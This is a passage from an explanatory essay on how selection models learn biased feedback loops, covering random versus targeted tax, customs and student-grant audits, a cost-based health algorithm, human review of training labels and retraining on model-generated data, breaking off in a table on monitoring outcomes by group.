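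The error from random sampling shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of audits, so increasing the sample from 600 to 15,000 would cut the error from 31% to about 6%. More audits may not reduce the bias of a model trained on targeted audits at all. Henderson and colleagues consider estimates unacceptable for many public purposes if they aren't guaranteed to be unbiased, and federal guidelines from 2018 asked agencies for "statistically valid" estimates of improper payments. A private company with no such duty might sensibly prefer the method with the 10% error.

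Pure targeting also recovered the most money, though only its lead over fully random selection exceeded the uncertainty. The test therefore showed no sign of a feedback loop that ruins a purely targeted system. But its design limited the harm from targeting mistakes, because it began with two years of random audits and every return available for selection came from a random sample. Henderson and colleagues warn that pure targeting may explore too little in a larger population. Their results show that an agency can get unbiased estimates for little lost revenue, but not that random audits raise revenue.

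### Unbiased data and the wrong target

Random audits can also be used to evaluate a selection system that was not trained on them. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods and calculated the range of disparities consistent with those estimates. They found that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

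Much of the gap arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit the government pays to low-income workers through the tax system. Auditors examine these claimants more often than most taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. This explains only part of the gap, because even among claimants the audit rate for Black taxpayers was 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate for others.

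Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 random audits to examine whether Black claimants underreported more tax, because the labels from operational audits came from a non-random selection of claimants. When they divided claimants into ten groups by the amount of tax underreported, Black claimants had the higher audit rate in every group.

They then used the random audits to simulate other rules for choosing whom to audit. They knew what each audit had found, so they could work out whom a rule would have selected and how much it would have recovered. One rule targeted overclaimed refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. It selected Black claimants at a higher rate than others, whereas a rule that targeted the largest total underreporting selected them at a lower rate. The IRS has said that its main programme for these claimants targets overclaimed credits.

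The choice of what a model predicts affects which returns it ranks highest. Suppose one claimant wrongly lists a child and receives $3,000 too much in credits, while another hides business income and underpays by $9,000, of which $2,000 is overclaimed credit. A model that predicts overclaimed credits ranks the first return higher, and a model that predicts total underpayment ranks the second higher. Elzayn and colleagues found that the claimants with the most underreporting tended to have hidden business income and were disproportionately not Black, while Black claimants' returns more often appeared to break the rules on claiming children.

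These simulated rules learned from random audits, so selective labels cannot explain the disparity. A larger random sample would help a model find overclaimed credits more accurately, but the model would still send auditors to the same people. The health model that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs had the same fault. Better data could still help with a smaller part of the problem. The audit gap was larger than the difference in overclaimed credits would justify, perhaps because data on things like child custody is less reliable for some groups.

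Changing the target would cost money, because the IRS can check a claim for a child by post but needs a more expensive audit to check business income. Those audits would find more unpaid tax overall. In September 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency would substantially reduce the number of postal audits focused on the Earned Income Tax Credit and certain other refundable credits.

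### Customs inspection when trade changes

Customs offices typically open between 1% and 5% of shipments and use what they find to train the system that chooses which ones to open next. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) uses data of a kind rare in this field, from three African countries that had inspected nearly every import for several years. The researchers therefore knew which shipments were fraudulent, including those a model would not have picked.

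They simulated a model that started with one month of data and retrained every week. The share of shipments it could inspect fell from 100% to 10% over the first weeks and then stayed there. One version always inspected the most suspicious shipments. Another spent nine tenths of its inspections on those and chose the rest at random. The table gives the extra duty each version collected, as a share of the most that any selection of the same size could have collected:

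| | Country M | Country N | Country T | Artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting only | 59.6% | 83.2% | 15.6% | 30.3% |
| 90% targeted, 10% random | 61.5% | 84.0% | 56.7% | 29.1% |
| Random only | 7.9% | 10.0% | 11.1% | 9.5% |

In country T, targeting alone ended up barely better than choosing shipments at random. Trade there had changed a great deal. For one class of goods, a third country displaced the two main suppliers from 2017. The targeting model kept selecting the kinds of shipment it already rated as risky, so its training data grew every week but included little about the new trade. The random inspections covered only about 1% of imports and can't have brought in much duty themselves, but they were valuable because the model learned from them.

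This is the clearest evidence so far that exploration can rescue a model that learns from the cases it selected, but it comes from only one of the three countries. In the other two the gain was one or two percentage points, and on the artificial data targeting alone did slightly better. Random checks seem more useful as protection against change than as a source of steady gains, and an office that inspects only suspicious cases may not notice when conditions have changed enough to make random checks necessary.

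Kim and colleagues also designed a more elaborate form of exploration that favours shipments for which the model's predictions are uncertain. Combined with targeting, it did slightly better than simple random choice in country T and slightly worse in the other two countries. Simple random choice also gives every shipment a known chance of inspection, which reweighting requires, and makes the system harder for smugglers to predict.

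### A random sample against a risk profile

Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant. From 2012 to 2023 the agency that pays it, DUO, used a risk profile to look for students who had only pretended to move out. The profile gave higher scores to students in vocational education, younger students and those registered close to their parents' address. Staff picked students for home visits partly by their scores. According to DutchNews.nl (2024), officials visited almost 27,000 students over those years and accused almost 10,000 of fraud.

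In 2023 journalists reported that 97% of the students in 376 cases handled by lawyers had a migration background. DUO commissioned a study from Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms for bias. DUO had also checked random samples of students, mainly to measure how well its process worked and how much money it was still losing. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used two of these samples to test the profile.

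The samples initially seemed to vindicate DUO, because officials found misuse about ten times as often among students selected by its usual process as among those chosen at random. In the random samples, they found misuse in 3.6% of 387 students in 2014 and 3.8% of 293 in 2017. Among students selected by the usual process, the figures were 38.9% in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019.

But that success came from the whole process, including the choices staff made, and did not show that each of the three criteria was useful. Algorithm Audit compared misuse between categories of student and found no reliable link with age. Type of education was linked to misuse in the 2014 sample but not in the 2017 one. Only distance from the parents' home had consistent support, and only for some distances. Dividing students into six levels of risk was no better supported than dividing them into two.

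The samples were very small for this purpose. The two percentages correspond to about 14 cases of misuse in 2014 and 11 in 2017, spread over all the categories of age, education and distance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a group with 3% misuse and one with 6%, DUO would have needed about 750 students in each group, more than twice as many in total as it checked in both years together. There may therefore be a link with age that the samples were too small to detect. Algorithm Audit recommended taking a larger random sample before developing any new profile.

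The home visit results are also less reliable than they look. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that DUO could withdraw a grant without hard evidence, sometimes after a few conversations with neighbours. If officials were more willing to rule against students with high scores, the score itself caused some of the tenfold difference.

Staff made the profile's bias worse. In 2014, students registered at zero distance from their parents had 3.7 times the average risk score but 8.3 times the average chance of a home visit. Algorithm Audit suspects that written instructions told staff to look for students who lived near their parents, which the score already took into account. Algorithm Audit's later *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* used national statistics on migration background and found that DUO had recorded more misuse among students with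 a non-European background, mainly because it had inspected them too much.

That is how a feedback loop starts, but this one did not escalate, because the profile was a fixed set of rules that did not learn from new visits. Its weights were based on a study of 934 students in 2010, and nobody had documented how DUO chose the comparison group. Algorithm Audit warns that any group over-represented in that study would have received too high a weight from then on. A model retrained each year on the visits would probably have done worse.

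In June 2023 the education minister informed the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that he had told DUO to check students only by random sample until further notice. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 350,000 students had received a risk score, and that in 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation. The government later decided to reverse every financial penalty from the risk-based checks.

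Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* found that a model used by Sweden's social insurance agency was more than 1.5 times as likely to select women as men for investigation, although random sampling had shown that women made no more mistakes than men in their benefit applications. Without the random sample, the agency could have argued that the model selected more women because they made more mistakes.

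Both agencies already had the evidence against their own systems. DUO's samples dated from 2014 and 2017, and Algorithm Audit found no sign that anyone had used them to look for bias before the scandal.

### The argument for checking people at random

The case for random checks rests on four claims:

1. An organisation that checks only suspicious cases cannot see its mistakes among the others.
2. No cheaper source of information would reveal those mistakes.
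3. Giving everyone the same chance of a check wrongs nobody.
4. What the organisation learns is worth the burden on the people it checks.

An organisation can sometimes find its mistakes without random checks. The IRS corrects many returns without an audit by comparing them with third-party information. But this information covers some kinds of income much better than others. Employers report wages, while a customer's cash payment to a self-employed builder may go unreported. Hidden business income mattered most in the study of racial disparities. In the Netherlands, Erasmus Magazine mentions instructions that excluded student housing from home visits. No number of visits under those instructions could show how much misuse there was in student housing.

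An outside auditor can learn a lot about possible bias in a risk profile without checking anyone. Holstege and colleagues grouped Dutch students by their characteristics, without data on anyone's migration background, and looked for the group that the profile most often marked as high risk. This group consisted largely of vocational students who lived near their parents, and it matched the groups that national statistics had shown to be at a disadvantage. The method is useful where privacy law keeps an agency from recording ethnicity, but it compares only how often the profile flagged each group. To find out whether those students also misused the student grant more often, an auditor needs outcomes from students the profile did not select.

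Reusing an old random sample costs an agency nothing and burdens nobody, but the sample can go out of date. In Country T, a sample from 2015 would have revealed little about trade in 2019. Agencies therefore need fresh random checks, though they can often manage with fewer by pooling recent years where little has changed or by combining random and targeted checks, as Henderson and colleagues did.

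**The claim that an equal chance of being checked wrongs nobody** is the weakest of the four. In the tax test, 53% of fully random audits found less than $200, so most of the people audited had done little or nothing wrong. The legal scholar Sarah Lawsky, whom Henderson and colleagues cite, has discussed why people may see such audits as unfair. Audits also burden some people more than others, even when everyone has the same chance of being picked. The IRS typically freezes a refund during an audit, which matters far more to a family on a low income. It also generally disallows the claim if a taxpayer does not reply to a postal audit, and a wealthy taxpayer can have an accountant handle the reply.

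Defenders of random checks can answer that targeting burdens innocent people too. Even with the best targeting in the tax test, over a third of audits found less than $200, and DUO visited about 17,000 students whom it did not then accuse. People chosen at random also know that the agency had no particular reason to suspect them, whereas a student visited because she attends a vocational college and lives near her mother has been treated as a suspect for those reasons.

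That reply justifies a lottery as the better of two burdens, but the people it selects still lose time and sleep for the sake of everyone else. The agency could pay them for the time a research audit takes, an idea Lawsky examined in *Fairly Random* (2008). It could also help them with the paperwork and release their refund during the audit. If the agency finds these measures too expensive, it should still count the expense that falls on taxpayers as part of the cost of the audits.

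The objection is much weaker when exploration offers people something, such as a loan or an interview. Most of the risk then falls on the organisation, although a borrower who defaults is worse off too. Unlike someone selected for an audit, the applicant can also refuse.

The difference should affect the choice of method. The uncertainty bonus that widened the range of interviewees in the hiring study would, in an audit system, send more inspectors to whichever groups the agency understood least. Henderson and colleagues found that a method of this kind audited more people with high incomes, whose tax returns are hard to predict, than pure targeting did, without recovering more money. In another country's benefit system, the unfamiliar group might be recent immigrants, and more people would object. Where a check is a burden, a plain lottery with published odds is easier to defend than an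 uncertainty bonus.

Random checks also raise a problem of consent. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) raised concerns about automated systems that experiment on people who may not know it. An agency that audits at random under a public programme is in a better position than a company that does so without telling people, because citizens can at least debate the programme and vote on it.

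Whether the knowledge gained from random checks is worth the burden depends mostly on how many of the checks are random. In the tax test, choosing every return at random gave up about 70% of the revenue. Choosing one return in ten at random and the rest with the model would give up about 7%, if each kind of audit performed as it did alone. Henderson and colleagues report that even a 10% random sample cut the bias of the model's population estimate by more than half.

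Audits can affect compliance as well as revenue. In *Against Prediction* (2007), the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued that targeting can increase total offending. If police concentrate on people who take little notice of the risk of being caught, people who are more easily deterred face less risk and may offend more. Random checks keep some risk in place for everyone. However, Henderson and colleagues cite research suggesting that an audit that finds nothing can make the taxpayer less compliant afterwards. They left deterrence out of their own test, so we cannot tell from its figures which effect is larger.

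European law gives agencies that profile people a reason to check some of them at random, separate from revenue or feedback loops. As Holstege and colleagues explain, a seemingly neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group can be lawful if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. An agency can hardly show that a criterion is appropriate without knowing whether it predicts misuse, and records from targeted checks are poor evidence of that. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2024), the government relied on Algorithm Audit's findings from the DUO samples when it conceded that type of education had not been a justified criterion.

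Some Dutch critics want to go further and abandon profiling. In June 2026 a state commission on discrimination and racism advised the government to stop using it in public services, according to Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026). DUO was by then preparing a new approach to fraud. In April the member of parliament Ergin had called for an outside test of that approach for bias before its introduction, in *Motie van het lid Ergin* (2026).

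Relying on random checks alone would remove the profile's bias, but it requires many more checks when misuse is rare. At the rate found in its random samples, DUO would have needed about 270,000 home visits to identify 10,000 cases, ten times as many visits as it made. About 260,000 of those visits would have been to students who had done nothing wrong.

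## Human review of training labels

A random check includes people the model would not have flagged, but somebody still has to record the result. Dutch officials did not need hard evidence to withdraw a student's grant, and a model trained on their decisions would also have learned their mistakes. Organisations often respond to this risk by promising a "human in the loop", a phrase that covers three different jobs.

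Reviewers of training labels can ask whether a label measures what the organisation wants to know, or check whether individual labels are correct. This is different from approving a model's decisions one at a time, as a loan officer does when she signs off a refusal. If she overturns a refusal, she helps that applicant but does not change the labels the model learned from, which led it to refuse similar people.

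### A health programme that predicted cost instead of illness

Large American health systems run programmes that provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments for patients with complex needs. Places are scarce, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs without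 using race.

The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Among people with the same number of conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year, so the model rated them as healthier than they were. The researchers suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including transport, childcare, discrimination and distrust of the health system.

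Checking individual labels would not have exposed the problem, because every dollar figure could be right. Obermeyer and colleagues instead trained three new models on the same patients and the same inputs, changing only the label, and compared the patients each model placed in its top 3%:

| Label | Share of top 3% who are Black | Share of all costs they account for | Share of all active chronic conditions |
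|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the training label from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The model became somewhat worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones, so the choice of label depends on what the programme is for.

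The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined health with cost, and the excess fell 84% to 7,758. Part of that drop comes from the test's design, because the new label included health and the test counted illnesses. The test also used past data, and the paper reports no results from hospitals that used the new label to select patients.

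The study's often-quoted rise in the Black share of automatic selections, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The rise measures the size of the gap rather than the effect of the new label, which is the 84% figure.

The study also shows that having people approve decisions can achieve little. Doctors made many of the final choices, and 19.2% of the patients who entered the programme were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference could be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have produced 26.9%. The doctors had each patient's records, but they chose from a list that the cost label had already shaped.

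This was mostly a fixed bias rather than a feedback loop, because insurers record costs for every patient, whatever their score. A weak loop is still possible, since the programme increases spending on some kinds of care, such as primary care appointments. Patients who got a place might therefore look more expensive the next year and keep it. If the programme prevented hospital stays, it would have the opposite effect. But only 1.3% of the patient records came from people in the programme, and the researchers' checks ruled out a large effect on the health measures they used. They did not follow the algorithm through several rounds of retraining.

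To copy the method, other organisations can take people with equal scores, compare groups among them on a second measure of the real aim, then train models on several candidate labels and see who each model would select. This does not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a technique that identified the least biased of the three health labels using a sample of 1,024 patients. The second measure also needs to be checked for bias. A diagnosis usually requires a visit to a doctor, and Black patients in the hospital study made fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year, against 4.9), so a count of diagnosed conditions may still understate their illness. Blood tests and blood pressure readings partly addressed this problem, because they also showed Black patients to be sicker at the same score.

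### Checking individual labels

Once an organisation has settled on a label, it can check whether people applied it correctly. A sound review takes eight steps:

1. Write down what counts as each label and what evidence a reviewer needs to assign it.
2. Draw a random sample of all training records. Add disputed cases, such as those in which somebody complained or appealed, but keep them in a separate pile.
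3. Remove the model's score, the earlier decision and the existing label from each file.
4. Give every file to two reviewers who work without consulting each other.
5. Measure how far they agree, overall and for each group of people in the files.
6. Send disagreements to a third reviewer or a discussion, and keep the original answers.
7. Correct the wrong labels. If the random sample contains many errors of one type or about one group, review more of those records.
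8. Retrain the model, and compare it with the old one on reviewed records that neither model has used for training.

Disputed cases contain more errors, so reviewing them is an efficient way to find errors, but they over-represent people who know how to complain. Reviewers can estimate how common errors are only from the random sample. If 20 of 400 randomly chosen labels are wrong, the error rate is about 5%, give or take two percentage points. If two reviewers each check all 400 files at 15 minutes a file, they will need 200 hours in total.

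The simplest measure of agreement is the share of files on which the reviewers give the same answer. It can mislead, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share to expect if each reviewer gave the same proportion of each answer but scattered them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

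Suppose two reviewers re-examine 200 files from a benefits agency and decide whether each contains evidence of misuse:

| | Reviewer 2: misuse | Reviewer 2: no misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1: misuse | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Reviewer 1: no misuse | 5 | 155 | 160 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The two reviewers agree on 180 of 200 files, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.90. Reviewer 1 finds misuse in 20% of files and reviewer 2 in 15%. By chance, both would say "misuse" in 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of files and "no misuse" in 0.80 × 0.85 = 68%, so the expected agreement, p_e, is 0.71. Kappa is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = 0.19 / 0.29, or about 0.66.

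If misuse were rarer, the same 90% agreement could mean very little. Suppose both reviewers find misuse in two files, each finds it in ten more that the other clears, and both clear the remaining 178. They still agree on 180 files, but kappa is only 0.11. The agency could not safely train a model on either reviewer's findings of misuse.

A low kappa may mean that the instructions are vague or that the cases are hard. If it is low for one group only, the instructions may not fit that group's circumstances. A high kappa shows that the reviewers are consistent, but reviewers with the same blind spot will agree on wrong labels.

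### Reviewing only the flagged cases

Many organisations have human reviewers check only the cases that a model has flagged, because those seem the most likely to be problems. This corrects cases that were wrongly flagged, but the data still reflects the model's original selection.

A hypothetical online platform has 5,000 messages from each of two groups, A and B, and 4% of each group's messages are abusive. An old filter flags four times as many messages from group B as from group A. In this simplified example, the filter is no better than chance at finding abuse within either group. Moderators read the flagged messages and wrongly label a few harmless ones as abusive. The platform stores everything else as acceptable.

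| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive messages | 200 | 200 |
| Messages the filter flagged | 200 | 800 |
| Labelled abusive before review | 12 | 48 |
| Labelled abusive after a perfect review of flagged messages | 8 | 32 |
| Abusive messages in a random sample of 500, on average | 20 | 20 |

The review removes every false accusation, but the data still shows four times as much abuse in group B. A filter trained on the corrected labels would flag messages from group B more readily, so most of the next batch of flagged messages would again come from that group. The random sample shows that the two groups have similar rates of abuse. The platform can train on that sample alone or combine it with the flagged messages using inverse probability weighting.

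Human review works for messages because each message contains everything a reviewer needs to label it. But reviewers can't label a loan that was never made as repaid or defaulted, because it has no repayment record.

### Reviewers who see the model's answer first

Removing the model's answer from the file takes effort, and many annotation tools instead display it as a suggested label and ask a person to confirm it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) used an experiment with 410 paid online workers to test how this affects the labels.

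The workers read excerpts from community conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination, and chose from 20 labels such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by the language model GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text that disclosed the AI source, or already highlighted on the screen.

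The workers chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when they could not see its suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they could. They therefore accepted more than two thirds of the suggestions that an unaided group would have left out. Telling them that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent this. When all five workers had to agree, seeing the suggestions raised the overlap from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and it was highest when the labels were already highlighted.

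GPT-4's suggestions didn't save the workers time. Workers took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although the longer times include an extra question about the suggestions. They felt more confident with the suggestions. They were no more likely to fail the questions that checked whether they understood the task, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

GPT-4's suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude. Unaided workers found four excerpts in which people said they based their vaccine decisions on data. Workers who saw the suggestions found 19, so the rarest personal motive became one of the more common ones.

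An organisation that tested its model against labels from reviewers who had seen the model's suggestions would overestimate its performance. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with the F1 measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a model assigns wrong labels or misses right ones. The same model scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided workers and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions. Agreement statistics such as kappa also rise, because five people who see the same suggestion share an influence besides the text. Kappa is therefore informative only if the reviewers worked without suggestions.

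The experiment does not show that the assisted labels were worse. These excerpts have no independent right answer, and the model may have reminded people of labels they had overlooked. The workers were not specialists, and experts with a stake in the community might have resisted its suggestions more. But a review is supposed to provide a second opinion, and most of that opinion came from the model. Replacing the people with a second model may not help. The labels from GPT-4 and Llama, another language model, matched each other better (0.62) than either set matched the unaided workers' labels (0.47 and 0.44).

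Hiding the suggestion for each case removes this influence. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found another influence that hiding suggestions would not remove. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on those answers classified groups as "more sad" 65% of the time.

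New participants then judged faces alongside the network. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. Before working with the network, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While working with it, their initial answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% in the last block of trials. Working with another person's answers produced no such drift.

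A reviewer who regularly uses a biased model may therefore bring its bias to a file even when the file doesn't show the model's score. In a second experiment, in which people estimated how many dots on a screen moved to the right, participants also underestimated how much a biased algorithm had affected them, so asking reviewers whether they feel influenced is a poor test. An accurate algorithm made people's own judgements more accurate. Half-second judgements of faces and dots differ greatly from reading a case file with written criteria, and nobody has shown that the effect is as large in file review. As a precaution, an organisation can choose reviewers who do not work with the model, and give them a few files whose correct answers it already knows from another source.

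Glickman and Sharot also found a good reason to correct labels even when the errors look small. They trained the network on four sets of labels:

| Labels | Share correct | Tilt towards "more sad" in the labels | Tilt in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct answers with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
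| Random answers with a slight tilt | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

The tilt was the same in the last three sets, but the network exaggerated it far more when the labels were noisy. If the labels hardly depend on the faces, the network makes the fewest errors by giving the more common answer every time. Correcting labelling mistakes can therefore reduce a model's bias even if the mistakes favour nobody.

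### Reviewers who share a bias

Reviewers who work independently of the model can still share the same biases. Two radiologists could grade the same knee X-ray separately, agree, and both miss whatever the standard scale doesn't measure. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research showing that doctors perceive Black patients differently, including their pain tolerance. If both reviewers of a medical file share that perception, adding a third who shares it won't correct the bias. The 50 people who judged the faces were, on average, biased in the same direction, so pooling their answers preserved the bias.

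Professionals can also influence what the file contains. In a trial that Obermeyer and colleagues describe, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, and the patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black. A reviewer reading the files afterwards would correctly find fewer tests and treatments for patients with white doctors, but would not learn that the racial match between doctor and patient was part of the reason.

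In other tasks, people disagree because of who they are, and a majority vote hides the disagreement. Suppose 80% of people in one community find a phrase insulting, but only 20% in another do. By majority vote, a panel of five from the first community will label it insulting about 94% of the time, and a panel from the second about 6% of the time. Members of each panel would mostly agree with each other, but the label would depend almost entirely on which community the platform recruits from.

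Schroeder and colleagues note that for subjects such as hate speech, differences between annotators can be worth keeping. An organisation can recruit reviewers from the groups its decisions affect, store each person's answer instead of only the majority's, and report where groups of reviewers disagree. It then has to decide openly whose judgement the model should follow. If an interface must show suggestions, Schroeder and colleagues propose also displaying the model's confidence or several alternatives. This might reduce the model's influence on reviewers, although they did not test it. Where the people concerned can report the outcome themselves, as patients can with pain, their reports are a better check than another panel of experts.

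### Models trained on other models' output

Some training labels now come from software instead of people. For example, photo software suggests tags, users accept them, and a later version of the software learns from the tagged photos. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) gave an early account of how bias develops in such a system.

In their model, each round adds m new examples with human labels and k with labels from the current model, and the developer then retrains on everything collected so far. Let δ be the most by which training exaggerates whatever bias the data contains. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the model's bias, measured as its distance from the human labels, never exceeds

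δ(m + k)/m.

Let h = m/(m + k) be the share of new labels that people supply, and b the model's long-run bias. The human labels have no excess bias, so the combined data has a bias of (1 − h)b. Training adds δ, so b = (1 − h)b + δ, which gives b = δ/h. The bias can therefore grow to twice δ if people supply half the new labels, and to five times δ if they supply a fifth.

Human labels thus limit how much the loop can amplify bias, but the limit is only useful if δ is small. Taori and Hashimoto illustrate this with pictures of women in healthcare who could be doctors or nurses. If two thirds of the pictures are labelled "nurse" and offer no further clue, a model that always picks the most likely label will label every one "nurse". A model that reproduces the proportions in its data will label two thirds of them "nurse", and retraining on its labels will do little harm.

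Their experiments produced both outcomes. In a collection of images in which half were dogs, the share that the model labelled as dogs rose by less than one percentage point over 90 rounds. In a collection of photographs of activities such as cooking, about 70% of the labels were female for the activities they examined, but the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when people supplied a fifth of the new labels and 95% when they supplied half. Raising the human share made little difference because most of the exaggeration happened in the first round of training, before the model had labelled anything, so a better training method would have helped more than extra labels.

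Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, extended this work to chains in which each model learns from its predecessor's labels, its generated images, or both. On a dataset of celebrity faces, accuracy fell by 15% and the minority group disappeared from the data. They also found harm when only the labels came from earlier models. They reduced the unfairness by filling each training batch according to quotas for combinations of group and label. Although such quotas can keep a group in the data, they don't correct wrong labels on its members.

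Later research has concentrated on whether checking can stop the decline. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed a model that retrains only on its own output, where a reviewer, either a person or a better model, accepts or rejects each example, throwing out those that look wrong. They prove, for a simple statistical model, that this filtering prevents collapse but that the retrained model ends up at the centre of the reviewer's own beliefs. A stricter reviewer changes how fast the model gets there but not where it ends up.

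Suppose the true value is 10 and the reviewer's beliefs centre on 11. Retraining with the reviewer's checks will move a model's estimate to 11. This improves an estimate that started at 13 but worsens one that started at 10.5. Checking therefore helps a poor model more than a good one, and early gains can stall or reverse unless the reviewer is unbiased. In a test with handwritten digits, a model that had seen only 500 real images produced much clearer digits after 40 rounds of retraining with checks, while one retrained without checks deteriorated badly.

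Later papers broadly agree. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) summarises evidence that even a small reserve of real data can stabilise training, and that human selection steers models towards the preferences of whoever selects. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a checked subset of model-generated data worked much better than training on unchecked data, and in some settings better than training on the full set of human-written examples. These results mostly concern output quality, which can improve while a model's treatment of different groups gets worse.

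Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small language model on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies and trained it on those, repeating this cycle five times. After each round, they tested how well it could identify the professions of real men and women, and scored the gap between the two groups. They also recorded its results on a general knowledge test and its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

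| Round | Gender gap score | Perplexity | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text only) | 13.2 | 16.1 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 13.6 | 42.0% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 12.8 | 39.5% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 12.1 | 35.5% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 11.5 | 33.8% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 10.6 | 32.1% |

The gap widened in the first round, when the general knowledge score had barely moved. By the third round, a developer would have seen a clear warning in that score. A developer who watched only perplexity would have thought the model was improving throughout, because perplexity kept falling. Proskurina and colleagues computed perplexity on each round's own training text, so the fall partly reflects that the model's writing had become easier to predict.

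The gap did not always keep growing. When the researchers prompted the model with three complete biographies instead of the opening of one, the gap score rose to 18.8 in the second round and fell back to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model was also much worse at identifying professions, so the smaller gap did not indicate recovery. The exact figures deserve little weight because the experiment used only one small model and the scores jumped by several points between rounds.

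In the version of the experiment shown in the table, the gap grew even though people had written nearly half the text. Each new biography began with 30 tokens (words or parts of words) from a real one. These openings came from the same biographies in every round, so later rounds added no new human text. Nobody checked the model's biographies before it trained on them, so the experiment does not show whether reviewers would have stopped the growth.

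The experiments on suggested labels and on sad faces give reasons to doubt two assumptions usually made in the work on model-made data, that human labels are independent of the model and that reviewers' beliefs don't change. If people supply half of all new labels but adopt two thirds of the model's bias because they see its suggestions, the long-run bias in the calculation above rises from 2δ to 6δ, the same as if they had supplied only a sixth of the labels independently. Two thirds is roughly the rate at which Schroeder's workers accepted labels they would otherwise have left out.

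An organisation can count its independent labels only if it records who or what produced each one, and whether any human labeller had seen a model's suggestion. Taori and Hashimoto mention a precedent at Google, where researchers worried that their translation system would learn from its own translations on the web. They began to watermark its output so that they could recognise it.

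## Monitoring outcomes by group over time

A lender can correct every label in its loan book and still fail to notice that one group gets fewer loans each year. To notice, it has to calculate the same few figures for each group whenever it retrains its model, and keep the old ones for comparison. Four are particularly useful:

| Measure, for each group | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
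| Selection rate (share approved) | Whether the group is losing access to loans | Whether the people refused would have repaid |
| Error rates (good applicants refused, bad ones approved) | Whether mistakes fall mainly on one group | Half the errors, unless the lender learns what refused applicants would have done |
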